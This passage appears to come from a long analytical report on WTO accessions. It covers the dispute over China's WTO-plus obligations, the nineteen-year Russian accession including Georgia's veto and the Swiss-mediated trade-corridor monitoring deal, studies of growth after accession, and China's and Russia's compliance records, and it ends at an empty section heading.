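WTO members were arguing about extra demands on applicants before China joined. At ministerial meetings in 1996 and 1998, some called these demands an abuse of economic power and warned against creating two classes of members. Others replied that existing members were still adding to their own commitments, so some reciprocity was fair.

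Qin's main objection is that a legal system should not have rules aimed at one member. Special treatment for developing countries is different, because any country with that status can claim it. Neither the protocol nor the working party report explains why China needed special rules, so Qin tries to reconstruct the reasons. The duty to let markets set prices is easy to justify, since WTO rules assume a market economy. Stricter rules on courts and transparency are harder to justify, because many other members had similar problems. The promises on foreign investment are the hardest to justify, because the WTO had no general investment rules for China to comply with. Major trading powers, however, wanted better access for their investors. Qin concludes that China received these terms mostly because of its importance in world trade.

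Gao and Zheng (2017) defend the extra obligations in *The WTO-Plus Obligations*, a chapter in a volume on accessions that the WTO co-published. They deny that the terms create two classes of members, arguing that each new member has different obligations because every accession is negotiated case by case. They also argue that WTO law keeps developing and that new members cannot simply copy the terms of earlier ones. They add that accessions respect the principle of non-discrimination and that the extra obligations fill gaps in the rules on anti-dumping, subsidies and safeguards.

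The case-by-case argument answers the charge only literally. There are many different sets of obligations, but almost all the extra ones fall on governments that joined late. The claim about legal development would be stronger if incumbents had accepted the same rules. Instead, they stated in China's working party report that its commitments were "solely those of China" and would not affect their own obligations or future negotiations.

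Gao and Zheng are partly right about non-discrimination. Qin accepts that a promise such as the one on export duties does not breach the MFN rule, because China owes it equally to every member. That defence fails for sections 15 and 16, which let importing countries treat Chinese goods worse than the same goods from elsewhere. Gao and Zheng see the special rules on anti-dumping and safeguards as filling gaps, while Qin thinks they weaken WTO discipline by making it easier to restrict trade.

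The most openly unequal of these terms were temporary. The safeguard and the yearly reviews have ended, and the key anti-dumping provision has expired, although governments still disagree about what its expiry changed. The export duty ban and the subsidy rule remain, and China has no practical way to remove them.

Qin proposed that members stop imposing WTO-plus obligations as a general rule, explain any exception in writing, and publish each new member's special duties in one place. Members have made some progress on publication. The WTO now has a public database of the commitments of all 38 governments that joined under Article XII, so applicants can see what incumbents obtained from earlier applicants, and incumbents can check it before deciding what to ask for.

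## Why Russia's accession took nineteen years

Russia applied to join the GATT in June 1993 and became a WTO member on 22 August 2012, after what was then the longest accession on record. It had been negotiating for more than eight years when China joined in December 2001, and it needed almost eleven more. China's entry affected the later talks. According to the Congressional Research Service report *Russia’s Accession to the WTO and Its Implications for the United States*, some members of the US Congress believed the United States had made mistakes with China and wanted to be sure that Russia's terms upheld WTO rules.

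Russia's accession took nineteen years because one obstacle followed another. Unfinished laws slowed the talks in the 1990s, and disputes over gas prices and farm trade slowed them in the 2000s. Russia then changed its plans, and Georgia, a small neighbour with a veto, refused to consent.

### Laws, gas and meat

Russia filed its memorandum in March 1994, and the working party first met in July 1995. Members spent most of the next two years asking about Russia's trade rules. Market access talks began in 1998 for agriculture, 1999 for services and 2000 for other goods, according to USTR's *Russian Federation*.

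Russia could hardly have moved faster. President Boris Yeltsin was in conflict with parliament, inflation was very high, privatisation went badly, and a financial crisis followed in August 1998. The country also lacked many of the laws a WTO member needs. In 2002 its lead negotiator said Russia had to prepare 42 major packages of legislation for parliament, according to slides by the economist David Tarr on the website of BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland. The final working party report lists more than 500 legal measures (USTR 2013).

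Vladimir Putin made accession part of his economic strategy after becoming president in 2000, and the government rewrote its customs code and other laws. His support for accession seemed to fade in his second term, which began in 2004, as the state took back control of oil and gas. Russian negotiators still completed deals with the European Union in 2004 and the United States in 2006.

The EU's main complaint was about gas. The Russian government kept the domestic price several times lower than the export price, as Ripinsky (2004) explained in *The system of gas dual pricing in Russia*. If a European company spends €100 to make a tonne of fertiliser, half of it on gas, a Russian competitor that pays a quarter as much for gas and the same for everything else spends €62.50. The EU called this an unfair subsidy, and Russia replied that it was legal. WTO rules mainly restrict subsidies to particular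 companies or industries, and cheap gas was available to buyers throughout Russia.

In the 2004 deal, Russia agreed to raise gas prices for industry gradually but kept the right to set them. The matter stayed open in the working party. The WTO's *Draft Report of the Working Party* (2005) has about six pages on pricing policies, twice as many as on investment rules, and the Congressional Research Service (2008) still listed energy prices among the open disputes.

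The United States and Russia signed their agreement on 19 November 2006. The part on tariffs and services was to take effect only when Russia joined the WTO, but Russia had to carry out the side agreements whether or not it had joined. These covered meat and poultry inspection, export duties on scrap metal, import licences for products with encryption, and intellectual property. Russia promised, for example, to close factories that made pirated discs. The United States therefore obtained some concessions almost six years before Russia became a member, although it kept complaining about how Russia carried them out.

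Farm trade took even longer to negotiate. Russia limited meat imports with quotas and accepted meat only from foreign plants that it had approved, which exporters saw as disguised protection. It also asked to be allowed to spend $9 billion a year on trade-distorting farm support, more than it was spending at the time. Its farmers wanted the government to be able to give them more help once imports increased.

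Russia's own position hardened from 2007, according to OSW's *Russia is finalising negotiations with the WTO* (2011), an analysis from a Polish government-funded research centre. In 2007 Russia put export duties on raw timber to help its sawmills, and the duties hurt paper and wood companies in Finland. Russia planned to raise the duty from 25% to 80%, and dropped the plan only at the end of 2010.

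### The plan to join as a bloc of three

On 9 June 2009, when Russia seemed close to joining, Putin announced that it would drop its separate application and join with Belarus and Kazakhstan as a customs union, a group of countries with a common external tariff. No group of applicants had joined that way before. WTO members and officials resisted, and the three governments went back to separate applications. The Congressional Research Service estimated that the episode delayed Russia's accession by about a year.

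The customs union itself went ahead. Its joint bodies now had authority over most customs matters and over certificates for imported food, so Russia could no longer keep some of its promises on its own. A few promises had also been lost when the three countries merged their rules, including one to accept foreign food safety controls that are as good as Russia's own. The negotiators therefore had to go back through the draft working party report. In February 2011 Maxim Medvedkov, Russia's chief negotiator, said they had reviewed nearly two-thirds of the changes, according to The Moscow Times' *WTO Talks Will Stretch Into May* (2011).

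Under the plan to join together with Kazakhstan and Belarus, Russia would have had to wait for the slowest of the three. Kazakhstan joined in 2015, and Belarus is still not a member.

In December 2009 Putin complained that some countries, including the United States, seemed to be hindering Russia's entry. Tarr disagreed at a discussion in Washington that month. He argued that members' demands were not unusual, except on gas prices (summarised in Carnegie Endowment, *Russia's Accession to the WTO*, 2009). The delay from the customs union plan supports his view, because Moscow caused it.

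### Georgia withdraws its consent

Georgia joined the WTO in June 2000, seven years after Russia had applied. If Russia had finished in the 1990s, Georgia would have had no say in its accession. A long accession gives other governments time to join first and make demands. *The 2012 WTO accession of Russia* (Medvedkov and Lyakishev, 2015) warns applicants to watch for such newcomers. Saudi Arabia, which joined only in December 2005, was the other country clearly withholding its consent in April 2008, according to *Georgia blocks Russia WTO membership talks* (Tashkevich).

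Georgia had approved Russia's entry in a bilateral deal in 2004. In 2006 Russia banned two of Georgia's main exports, wine and mineral water. Russian officials said the products were unsafe, while Georgia called the ban political and asked to renegotiate the deal. An aide to Putin mocked the request with a Russian saying about a man who gives his word and takes it back, according to The Moscow Times' *Georgia Says It Wants to Review Its WTO Deal*. But Russia could do little about the request, because Georgia could still object to the final package.

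That October, Georgia wrote to the working party's chair that it could not take part in any more meetings, as Dawn's *Georgia moves to block Russia's WTO path* reported. Because working parties act by consensus, the letter stopped formal meetings. The last one had been on 23 March 2006, according to a WTO status page, and the next took place in November 2011. Members kept negotiating informally, and in *A podium perspective* (2015) the working party's last chair recalls that the real work happened "beyond the gavel".

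Georgia's demands shifted from wine to customs control on its border with Russia. Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions on that border, had broken away from Georgia with Moscow's support, and goods entered them from Russia without passing Georgian customs. On 21 November 2006, two days after the American deal, Georgia said it would approve Russia's entry only if Georgia regained control of the customs posts there (RFE/RL (2006)). In April 2008 it broke off talks because Russia was strengthening its ties with the two regions.

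Russia and Georgia fought a five-day war in August 2008, after which Russia recognised both regions as independent states and kept troops in them. This made the customs demand far harder to meet, because accepting Georgian officers at the posts would have meant acknowledging that the land belonged to Georgia. President Dmitry Medvedev said Russia would sooner do without the WTO than accept such a change, according to VietNamNet's *Russia not to change Georgia policy for WTO membership*.

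### Why the larger powers did not outvote Georgia

The WTO's written rules allow accession by a two-thirds majority, so Russia could have joined over Georgia's veto with the votes of 102 of the 153 members at the time. Foreign minister Sergei Lavrov hinted at this option several times in 2011, and Georgia's ambassador in Geneva said Russian negotiators had openly threatened to skip the working party and seek a majority at the December ministerial meeting. A Russian source denied this, according to Reuters' *Georgia says Russia threatens to ignore WTO veto* (2011).

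Winning the vote would have been difficult even with wide support, because many small delegations do not attend General Council meetings and every absence would have counted against Russia (Civil.ge, *Lavrov Says Russia Can Join WTO Bypassing Georgia*, 2011). The United States also opposed bypassing Georgia. Michael McFaul, President Obama's adviser on Russia, said in April 2011 that it would not solve the dispute, and proposed making the crossings transparent without Georgian officers. That October, two US senators urged the administration not to sacrifice Georgia's security for Russia's entry (The Moscow Times, 2011).

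The larger members probably also wanted to protect their own vetoes. A WTO spokesman told Reuters that every member government wanted to keep deciding by consensus. Outvoting Georgia would have set a precedent for outvoting any member, including the United States and the EU, which use the same veto to obtain terms from applicants.

In October Lavrov suggested another solution, in which Russia's WTO obligations would not apply to Georgia (The Messenger). Non-application could have governed trade between the two countries after accession, but Georgia would still have had to refrain from blocking Russia's admission.

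### What Georgia got from the Swiss agreement

Switzerland mediated the talks between Russia and Georgia. It had represented each country's interests in the other since they broke off relations in 2008. After a round in August 2011 failed, Georgia complained in a letter to all WTO members that Russia had refused every key element of its request (The Moscow Times' *Georgia Sends Letter on WTO Talks* (2011)). Georgia accepted a Swiss text on 27 October, Russia followed within days, and the two signed it on 9 November.

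The agreement avoids the question of whose border it is. It defines three "trade corridors" by map coordinates without naming any place, according to Civil.ge's *Georgia-Russia WTO Deal in Details* (2011). One runs along the Abkhaz coast, one goes through South Ossetia via the Roki tunnel, and one crosses the undisputed part of the border. A private company, chosen by Switzerland and paid by Russia and Georgia, has staff at both ends of each corridor but not inside Abkhazia or South Ossetia. No one doing the main monitoring may be Russian or Georgian.

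Before a lorry bound for Abkhazia reached the terminal near Adler, in Russia, the Russian customs service would send data on the cargo to the company. At the terminal, the company's staff would watch the inspection and could recommend a closer check. They would confirm that the cargo carried an electronic seal, and a satellite system would track it through the corridor. The company would report to Switzerland and to a joint committee of the three governments. If that committee could not settle a dispute within a month, either side could take it to binding arbitration.

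In a statement printed in The Messenger's *Georgia’s MFA releases statement on Russia’s accession to the WTO* (2011), Georgia's foreign ministry said the agreement contained everything it had demanded since the start of the talks. This is hard to reconcile with Georgia's earlier demand for control of the customs posts, which it did not get. The agreement also did not end the wine ban. Still, Georgia got much more than Russia's earlier offer to publish trade data and lift part of the ban.

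*Crossing Borders, Validating Sovereignty* (Alexseev 2012) shows that Russia read the same text very differently. A Russian foreign ministry spokesman argued that using separate terminals amounted to treating Abkhazia and South Ossetia as their own customs territories, which supported their claim to independence. He added that the deal did not cover military shipments, that Georgia could not see the confidential data, and that Russia was not responsible for seals that stopped working inside the two regions.

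Georgia's larger problem was that it gave up its veto long before monitoring could begin. Russia became a member in August 2012, but Georgia did not sign a contract with a monitoring company until 2017, and the conditions for carrying out the agreement were in place only in February 2019, according to the Swiss government's *Switzerland's Good Offices* (2019). This is only one case, but it suggests that an existing member of an AI agency could face the same problem if it agreed to admit an applicant in exchange for inspections. It would be safer to have the inspections running before it agreed.

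Georgia's veto lasted five years but seems to have delayed Russia's accession by much less. Russia and the EU did not settle their last economic disputes, over meat quotas, food safety, timber and car factories, until 21 October 2011. The working party adopted the whole package on 10 November, the day after Georgia signed, so Georgia was the only remaining obstacle for about three weeks. The veto may also have slowed the other negotiations, since members had less reason to settle hard questions while the working party could not adopt anything.

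### Jackson–Vanik and four months of non-application

Ministers approved Russia's terms on 16 December 2011. The United States had supported Russia's entry for years, but it invoked non-application against Russia the same day.

The reason was an American law, the Jackson–Vanik amendment to the Trade Act of 1974, which denies normal tariff treatment to communist countries that restrict emigration. Congress wrote it with the Soviet Union in mind. By 2011 it had little practical effect on Russia, which had received normal treatment since June 1992. But the president had to confirm twice a year that Russians were free to emigrate, and Congress could overrule the finding. The WTO's most-favored-nation rule allows no such conditions, so until Congress changed the law, the United States would have broken that rule from Russia's first day as a member.

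Non-application avoided the breach, but it also meant that from 22 August 2012 Russia owed its new commitments to other members and not to the United States. American exporters probably kept ordinary tariff rates under a 1990 trade agreement, but their government could not bring a WTO dispute against Russia. The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative urged Congress to act so that American companies would have the same benefits as their foreign competitors (USTR's *U.S. Trade Representative Kirk Welcomes Russia's Acceptance of WTO Terms*).

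The House voted to lift the law for Russia on 16 November 2012, by 365 to 43, and the Senate on 6 December, by 92 to 4. President Obama signed the bill on 14 December, and the United States and Russia withdrew non-application on 21 December. The act also replaced one human rights measure with another by imposing sanctions on Russians linked to the death in custody of the lawyer Sergei Magnitsky.

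Congress voted well before China's accession. It had less reason to hurry with Russia, which bought only 0.6% of American exports in 2010. Congress still acted within four months of Russia's accession, and the large majorities suggest that few members wanted exporters to bear the cost for long.

### What Russia agreed to

By the end, Russia had made 57 bilateral deals on goods and 30 on services, according to a WTO summary that pvs.ru reposted. The whole package was more than 2,000 pages long (The Moscow Times, 2012). The table lists the main terms, and most of its figures come from the Congressional Research Service.

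| Subject | Russia's commitment |
|---|---|
| Tariff ceilings | 7.8% on average, compared with actual tariffs of 10% in 2011 |
| Aircraft | Tariff on wide-body jets cut from 20% to 7.5% |
| Pork | No duty within a 400,000-tonne quota and 65% outside it, then a flat 25% from 2020 |
| Farm support | At most $9 billion a year, falling to $4.4 billion by 2018; no export subsidies |
| Timber exports | Duties of 13–15% within quotas |
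| Gas prices | Commercial terms for business users; the state may still set household prices |
| State companies | Gazprom, the state gas company, reported to the WTO as a state trading enterprise |
| Transparency | Draft trade rules published in advance, normally with at least 30 days for comment |
| Optional agreements | Tariff-free trade in computers and similar goods; talks on opening government contracts within four years |

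WTO members ordinarily accept tariff ceilings and limits on farm support. Russia's promises on gas prices, timber duties and the optional agreements go beyond what the general rules require.

The gas commitment is weaker than it looks because it only requires gas producers to cover their costs and make a profit on sales to business, which they can do at a price well below the one Germany pays. Medvedkov said Russia would keep its ability to set pricing formulas for the "indefinite future" (Amos 2011).

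Russia avoided the harshest of China's terms. Its protocol has no clause that lets importing countries use third-country prices in anti-dumping cases, no special safeguard against its goods and no yearly WTO reviews. The United States and the EU had both classified Russia as a market economy in 2002, so they had little basis to ask for the pricing clause. The EU later found a partial substitute in cases against Russian fertiliser and steel pipes, where it used the export price of gas instead of the price the producers had paid, which raised the dumping margin.

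The missing safeguard probably has more to do with what Russia sells. Most American imports from Russia were oil and other raw materials, and no textile or tyre industry was lobbying Congress against them. The Congressional Research Service (2007) reported that some members of Congress wanted protection for import-sensitive industries, but the final terms single out no Russian goods. Congress also required the American government to report on Russia's compliance, which served some of the purposes of a WTO review without needing anyone else's consent.

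Russia did better than most applicants on banking too. It let foreigners wholly own banks, up to a limit of half the sector, but refused to let foreign banks open branches, which its central bank could not have regulated as closely as subsidiaries. According to Tarr, the United States had demanded that every other applicant except the least-developed countries allow branches. Russia also kept its export duties on oil and gas, while China had given up most of its export taxes.

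### Could an energy exporter afford to wait?

A common explanation for the delay is that Russia had little to gain from joining. It sold mainly oil and gas, and buyers seldom restrict imports of fuel they need. OSW points out that WTO rules cover energy trade only to a limited extent. American imports from Russia grew from $7.8 billion in 2000 to $26.8 billion in 2008 without Russian membership, largely because of higher prices for oil and other raw materials. Chinese manufacturers, by contrast, faced hundreds of anti-dumping cases while China was outside the WTO.

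The timing only partly fits this explanation. Putin's interest in the WTO faded when oil income was growing. But he announced the customs union plan in June 2009, during a deep recession, when an energy exporter should have been most eager to join. Russia made its last concessions in 2011, when oil cost more than $100 a barrel for most of the year.

The experience of other energy exporters does not settle whether oil slowed Russia's accession. Algeria, Iran and Iraq are still outside the WTO, and Kazakhstan took almost twenty years to join, but Oman took under five. War, sanctions and domestic politics affected several of these cases, so oil cannot explain all the difference.

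A World Bank study from 2004, which the Congressional Research Service summarises, estimated that accession would raise Russia's GDP by 3.3% in the medium term and 11% in the longer term. By far the largest part of the gain would come from opening banking, telecoms, transport and other services to foreign companies, which would make Russian industry more productive, and only a small part from better prices for exports. Even if the estimate is roughly right, Russia's government could have opened those sectors without joining the WTO. Waiting therefore did much economic harm only if the government needed the WTO to overcome resistance at home. The study predicted that producers of machinery, food and building materials would lose from foreign competition, which gave them a reason to resist.

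Russia seems to have won exceptions in the sectors it cared about most, such as gas, banks and cars, because it could wait. Until 2018, it kept a scheme that rewarded car makers for using Russian parts, although WTO rules forbid such schemes, and the EU obtained compensation for its parts makers. Russia's tariff ceilings average about two percentage points lower than China's. OSW expected them to change little in practice because Russian tariffs were already fairly low. But Shepotylo and Tarr, in *Impact of WTO Accession and the Customs Union*, compared tariffs product by product and found that the commitments would lower them significantly by 2020. Their method is more precise, and their finding suggests that Russia made fairly ordinary concessions on goods despite its strong position.

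## Whether demanding terms changed what new members did

Russia and China each accepted more binding commitments than almost any other new member, but a commitment may not change policy. Tang and Wei (2008), in *The Value of Making Commitments Externally*, looked for a record of which commitments each new member had kept and found none. The WTO's trade policy reviews came closest, but WTO staff convinced Tang and Wei that the reviews could not be used to check whether each commitment had been kept. Most statistical research therefore measures growth, investment or trade instead, and anyone who wants to judge compliance has to do it country by country.

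### Growth and trade after strict entry

The former colonies that entered the GATT by sponsorship make a useful comparison group, because nobody asked them to reform. Tang and Wei studied developing countries that joined between 1990 and 2001, using data from 1981 to 2003. Of the 25 that had negotiated their entry, 18 grew faster in the first years after joining than in the eight years before, compared with only 8 of the 17 former colonies.

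The regressions compare each entrant's change in growth with the change in developing countries that were not joining. Growth in the countries that negotiated picked up in the year before entry and stayed higher for about five years. This left their economies about 20% larger than they would otherwise have been, roughly what an extra 3.7 percentage points of growth a year for five years would produce. In the former colonies, growth was 0.8 percentage points higher in the second year after joining, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

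Investment followed the same pattern. By the third year, the ratio of private investment to GDP had risen by about 18% in countries that had negotiated, equivalent to a rise from 15% of GDP to almost 18%. In the former colonies the ratio rose by about 3%, which again was not a significant change.

Tang and Wei also counted the commitments of 15 countries that had joined since 1995. Countries that made more commitments tended to grow faster, especially where regulation and the rule of law were weak, and they infer that outside commitments can partly substitute for good government. The evidence for this is thin, since one version of the test divides the 15 countries into groups of six, five and four.

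Allee and Scalera (2012), in *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations*, studied trade in all countries from 1950 to 2006. They distinguished early GATT members from former colonies that joined almost automatically and from states that went through a rigorous accession. States that liberalised most to join gained the most trade, particularly in the first years after entry, and those that liberalised little gained none. This helps explain why earlier research that treated all members alike had trouble finding any effect of membership on trade.

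However, one of their measures of liberalisation counts tariff cuts that a government made for its own reasons between applying and joining, as China did in the 1990s, the same as cuts that a working party demanded. The codebook, Allee and Scalera's *Description of Variables in the Dataset* (2012), defines this measure as the difference between a country's average tariff in the year it applied and in the year after it joined.

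### Reform during the talks

Brotto, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *Committing to Grow*, an IMF working paper, concentrate on the years before entry, when applicants carry out many of their reforms. Their sample covers 150 developing and transition economies from 1951 to 2019, including 32 that joined by negotiation after 1995. They track each applicant's progress with an index:

index = questions answered so far ÷ questions answered by the end of the talks

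Viet Nam, for example, had answered 655 questions by its first working party meeting in July 1998 and answered 3,511 in all, so its index that year was 0.19. The main result, with growth in GDP per person written as a fraction, is:

growth = 0.027 × index + 0.036 × (joined the WTO by negotiation) − 0.001 × (any GATT or WTO member) + other factors

The other factors include the previous year's income, investment, trade, and fixed differences between countries and between years. During the talks the index averages 0.56, so an applicant grew about 0.56 × 2.7, or 1.5, percentage points faster than it otherwise would have. After entry, it grew about 3.5 points faster. The estimate for the talks is fairly imprecise and significant only at the 10% level. Membership without a WTO negotiation had no measurable effect.

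Across these accessions, applicants that answered more questions also tended to enact more laws (a correlation of 0.77) and make more commitments (0.69). As applicants progressed through the questions, they also tended to reform trade, finance and product markets, but not labour markets.

Viet Nam and Comoros show the process more directly. In October 2004, members asked Viet Nam for a timetable for treating foreign and domestic investors alike. Viet Nam replied that it was drafting a single investment law for both. Its National Assembly passed the law in 2005, and it took effect in July 2006, before Viet Nam joined. In Comoros, a state company had the sole right to import rice. Members kept asking about it, and the government, reluctant at first, ended the monopoly by decree in June 2023, about a year before Comoros joined.

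The index always ends at 1, so it measures how far an applicant has come, not how much members demanded. Mongolia answered 146 questions and Ukraine 3,810, but both finish with the same score. An earlier index by Chemutai and Escaith (2017), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Economic Effects of WTO Accession*, compares the content of commitments but does not change over time.

The best evidence in *Committing to Grow* that strictness mattered comes from comparing groups of applicants. Those that faced more than the median of 875 questions gained 2.1 points of growth during the talks, compared with 0.8 for the rest, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The difference by length of negotiation is clearer. Applicants with long negotiations gained 2.1 points, compared with 0.5 for those with short ones. Brotto and colleagues suggest that longer talks involved more reform, but talks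 can also run long because of a war or a bilateral quarrel, as Russia's did in part.

### Would the new members have reformed anyway?

All three studies face a selection problem. Suppose a new government decides to privatise industry and open its markets, and applies to the WTO as part of the same programme. If growth then rises by two percentage points, someone who simply compares growth before and after would attribute the whole rise to the WTO, even if the government would have made the same reforms without applying.

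Tang and Wei use the long gap between application and entry to separate the effect of accession from the effect of having a reform-minded government. Such a government should affect growth soon after it applies, regardless of when the country joins. They find that growth rises two to four years after application, but this rise fades, and a second begins as entry approaches. They also use a method from the economist James Heckman to estimate which countries were likely to be members and correct for unobserved differences. The correction makes little difference to the results.

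The second rise is good evidence against the simplest version of the problem. It would be stronger if applicants had no influence over when they joined. Tang and Wei argue that incumbents largely control the date, and cite Mexico's role in China's accession. But Russia delayed its own entry with the customs union plan, and China moved closer to entry once its leaders overruled the ministries. A government may finish the talks when it is ready to reform, in which case it partly chooses the timing of its entry too.

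The selection problem might be smaller if countries joined for political reasons. Davis and Wilf argue that common foreign policy interests attract applicants that are not yet free traders. If so, entrants were not simply the countries already most committed to open markets. But closeness to the United States could also bring investment and aid that raise growth independently of the WTO.

Brotto and colleagues check whether a reforming leader in each country could explain their results. Of 34 new members, only 12 had the same chief executive at application and at entry, and six of those leaders had been in power for more than ten years when their country applied. They also predict each applicant's progress from that of its nearest neighbour, or of the country that joined at about the same time, and get similar estimates. When they substitute a randomly chosen country, the effect disappears.

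These checks account less well for the economic collapse that followed communism. Half of the 32 entrants in the sample were former Soviet or Yugoslav republics, Bulgaria or Albania. On average, the entrants' economies shrank by 2% a year in the five years before they applied and grew by 3.1% a year in the five years after. Much of that turnaround is probably recovery from the collapse. Adjusting for each year removes the effect of worldwide booms and slumps, but not of a recovery confined to one region. An applicant's neighbour is likely to be recovering at the same time, but a randomly chosen country usually is not, so the test using random countries cannot rule out a regional explanation.

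In Tang and Wei's sample, 14 of the 25 countries that negotiated were transition economies. Among the others, growth still rose significantly in the first two years after entry, so the recovery cannot explain all of the growth, but the effect was smaller and shorter. The comparison group also included Russia, Kazakhstan and Syria, which were still outside the WTO. Countries that finished their talks may have had more capable or stable governments than those that did not.

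Demanding negotiations probably caused some reforms that would otherwise have come later or not at all. The estimate of a 20% larger economy is much less certain. Growth is also a poor guide to any single member's conduct. Russia made more commitments than any other country in the IMF paper's sample, yet it was one of the three whose growth worsened most after entry. Falling oil prices and sanctions are more likely causes of that decline than the terms it accepted.

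### China's laws, tariffs and lost cases

*Explaining the Limits of the WTO in Shaping the Rule of Law* (Du and Kong, 2020) reports that China reviewed and revised more than 3,000 laws and regulations to meet its obligations. The Chinese government says local authorities dealt with another 190,000 policies and rules. China's average tariff fell from 15.3% in 2001 to 9.9% in 2005, as promised, and by January 2005 China had removed import quotas, licences and similar limits on 424 products. It later cut its average tariff further than required, to 7.5% in 2020. By then 531,000 companies were trading abroad, about fifteen times as many as had permission before accession.

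China was much slower to report its subsidies. WTO members must notify them regularly, but China sent its first list in April 2006, more than four years after it joined. It reported no local government subsidies until July 2016, when it listed 100 programmes for 2001 to 2014. It listed 420 local programmes for 2017 and 2018 alone, so the 2016 list was probably far from complete.

When China lost disputes, it usually changed the measure at issue, often late and sometimes narrowly. After the ruling on rare earths, it ended its export quotas in January 2015 and its export duties that May. But it kept duties on other minerals, and the United States and the EU had to file new complaints in July 2016 about materials such as cobalt, copper and graphite. A member that loses a WTO case has to stop the breach by a deadline but owes no compensation for the years before that, so China could collect an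 unlawful duty until another member challenged it and won.

The ruling on publications and films led to even less. China kept its state monopoly on importing films. In 2012 it settled with the United States by raising its annual quota of revenue-sharing foreign films from 20 to 34. In another case that year, a panel found that China had unfairly shut out foreign card payment companies. China granted the first licence to a foreign network, American Express, in 2020.

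Precise promises were at least easy to judge. China had agreed to limit trade-distorting support for each farm product to 8.5% of the value of its output. In 2019 a WTO panel found that support for wheat and rice had exceeded this limit every year from 2012 to 2015. The parties mainly disputed how to calculate the support, since the limit was clear.

### The American verdict and the replies

In January 2018 the US Trade Representative (USTR) told Congress that the United States had erred in supporting China's entry on terms that failed to secure an open, market-oriented trade regime. Later administrations agreed, and in the Biden administration's last report on China, USTR (2025) concluded that the state still directed the Chinese economy after 23 years of WTO membership. A 2000 law requires USTR to report every year, so the American review of China's compliance has continued long after the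 WTO's own yearly reviews ended in 2011.

USTR attributes the "vast majority of the harm" to China's state-led economy and much less to breaches of existing rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling, USTR Says*, a law firm's summary of one of the reports. The latest edition, USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026), lists industrial plans, state-owned enterprises and technology transfer first among its specific concerns. It also has a section on translating trade rules, one of the duties China fell behind on in its first year. Its section on how to respond covers American trade tools, domestic manufacturing, talks with China and work with like-minded partners.

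WTO law's definition of a subsidy helps explain the American frustration. The rules cover support from a government or a "public body". In 2011 the Appellate Body held that state ownership alone does not make a company a public body. So if a state-owned mill sells cheap steel to a washing machine factory, a country that wants to impose a duty on the washing machines has to show that the mill exercises governmental authority. Evidence of that can be hard to get when officials and Communist Party committees give instructions informally. In the same case, though, the Appellate Body accepted that China's state-owned commercial banks were public bodies, so the test can be met.

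Some trade scholars think the problem is that other members hardly used the rules they had. In *Disciplining China's Trade Practices at the WTO* (2018), James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu of the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free trade, found that China had responded to almost every completed complaint by opening its market to some degree. They urged the United States to bring more cases. Weihuan Zhou, Henry Gao and Xue Bai argued in 2019 that other members had also made little use of two commitments China had made about state companies. China had promised that these companies would buy and sell on commercial grounds and that the government would not influence their decisions, directly or indirectly. It had also accepted a rule that makes subsidies easier to challenge when state companies are the main recipients.

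Du and Kong criticise what people expected of China's WTO membership more than the terms themselves. American and European politicians had predicted that membership would strengthen the rule of law in China, and some hoped it would lead to democracy. But WTO rules mostly require governments to publish trade measures, apply them uniformly and let independent tribunals review official decisions. A state can do much of this while still using law as an instrument of control, so membership helped somewhat but could never have achieved what its supporters hoped for.

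Both sides are partly right about state control. China's terms contain stronger promises about state companies than USTR's complaint implies, and because members rarely brought cases over them, nobody can show that they were useless. However, a complainant would have had to prove for each company that officials influenced particular purchases, using evidence that China controls. More cases would probably have ended more individual subsidies and restrictions, but it is hard to see how they could have separated the Chinese state from its companies.

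USTR is also an interested party. In January 2026 a WTO panel upheld a Chinese complaint against four American energy tax credits, and USTR (2026) replied that existing rules cannot deal with China's excess capacity. China now publishes its own reports on American compliance, and in October 2025 it used one to call on the United States to withdraw its "reciprocal tariffs" and meet its WTO obligations, as China Daily reported.

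### Russia's record after 2012

Russia at first cut tariffs as it had promised. By October 2012 a third of the planned cuts were in force and another quarter were due within three years, according to Amos (2012), and customs data for September showed no surge in imports.

Russia protected its car industry in another way. On 1 September 2012, ten days after joining, it introduced a recycling fee on vehicles. Manufacturers in Russia could avoid the fee by promising to recycle their own cars, while importers had to pay. In July 2013 the EU challenged the fee in the first WTO complaint against Russia. Russia extended the fee to domestic manufacturers from January 2014, but then gave them subsidies that offset much of the cost. It has raised the fee several times since. The tariff on cars fell as agreed, but the fee took away part of the benefit to importers.

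The EU also complained that Russia was charging more than its bound tariffs on some goods, including paper, which faced duties of 10% or 15% despite a ceiling of 5%. A panel agreed in 2016, and Russia reported the following year that it had corrected the rates. The case was easy to decide because the panel could compare Russia's customs tariff with its schedule of bound rates line by line.

After Western governments imposed sanctions over Ukraine, Russia banned most meat, dairy products, fish, fruit and vegetables from the EU, the United States and several other countries in August 2014. The ban plainly conflicts with the ordinary GATT rules, but no member brought a dispute over it. The governments it hurt were also restricting trade with Russia, and probably did not want a panel to examine their reasons.

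Ukraine did bring a case against Russia about transit. From 2016 Russia stopped Ukrainian lorries and trains from crossing its territory directly to Kazakhstan, forcing them to go through Belarus, and it banned transit altogether for some goods. Russia invoked Article XXI of the GATT, which lets a member take action it considers necessary for its essential security in time of war or another emergency in international relations. It argued that no panel could review such a decision.

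The panel, which reported in April 2019, rejected that argument but let Russia keep the restrictions. It held that judges can decide for themselves whether a war or emergency exists, and that the measure must have some plausible connection to the security interest. The government decides what is necessary within those limits. The conflict between Russia and Ukraine clearly qualified. The ruling stops a member from calling an ordinary trade dispute a security matter, but it also means WTO commitments give little protection between states in open conflict.

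After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 13 governments and the EU announced in March 2022 that they might suspend MFN treatment for Russia, citing their own security interests. The US Congress ended normal trade relations with Russia that April, less than ten years after lifting the Jackson–Vanik amendment for it. In June the United States raised duties on many Russian goods to 35%. Russia remained a member because the WTO has no ordinary procedure for expelling members.

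Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Russia Moving Away from WTO Principles but U.S. Has Little Recourse* summarises USTR's report for 2022. Russia had made significant changes to its trade laws to join, but later reversed course with import bans, high tariffs on some industrial goods and export limits. The firm's *U.S. Trade with Russia Declining Amid Sanctions, WTO Noncompliance* adds that Russia required first government bodies, then state companies and eventually private companies to favour domestic products. USTR saw little it could do, because trade between the United States and Russia was already disappearing. A government that has lost most of the benefits of membership in other members' markets has little reason to keep its promises to those members.

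### Which promises held

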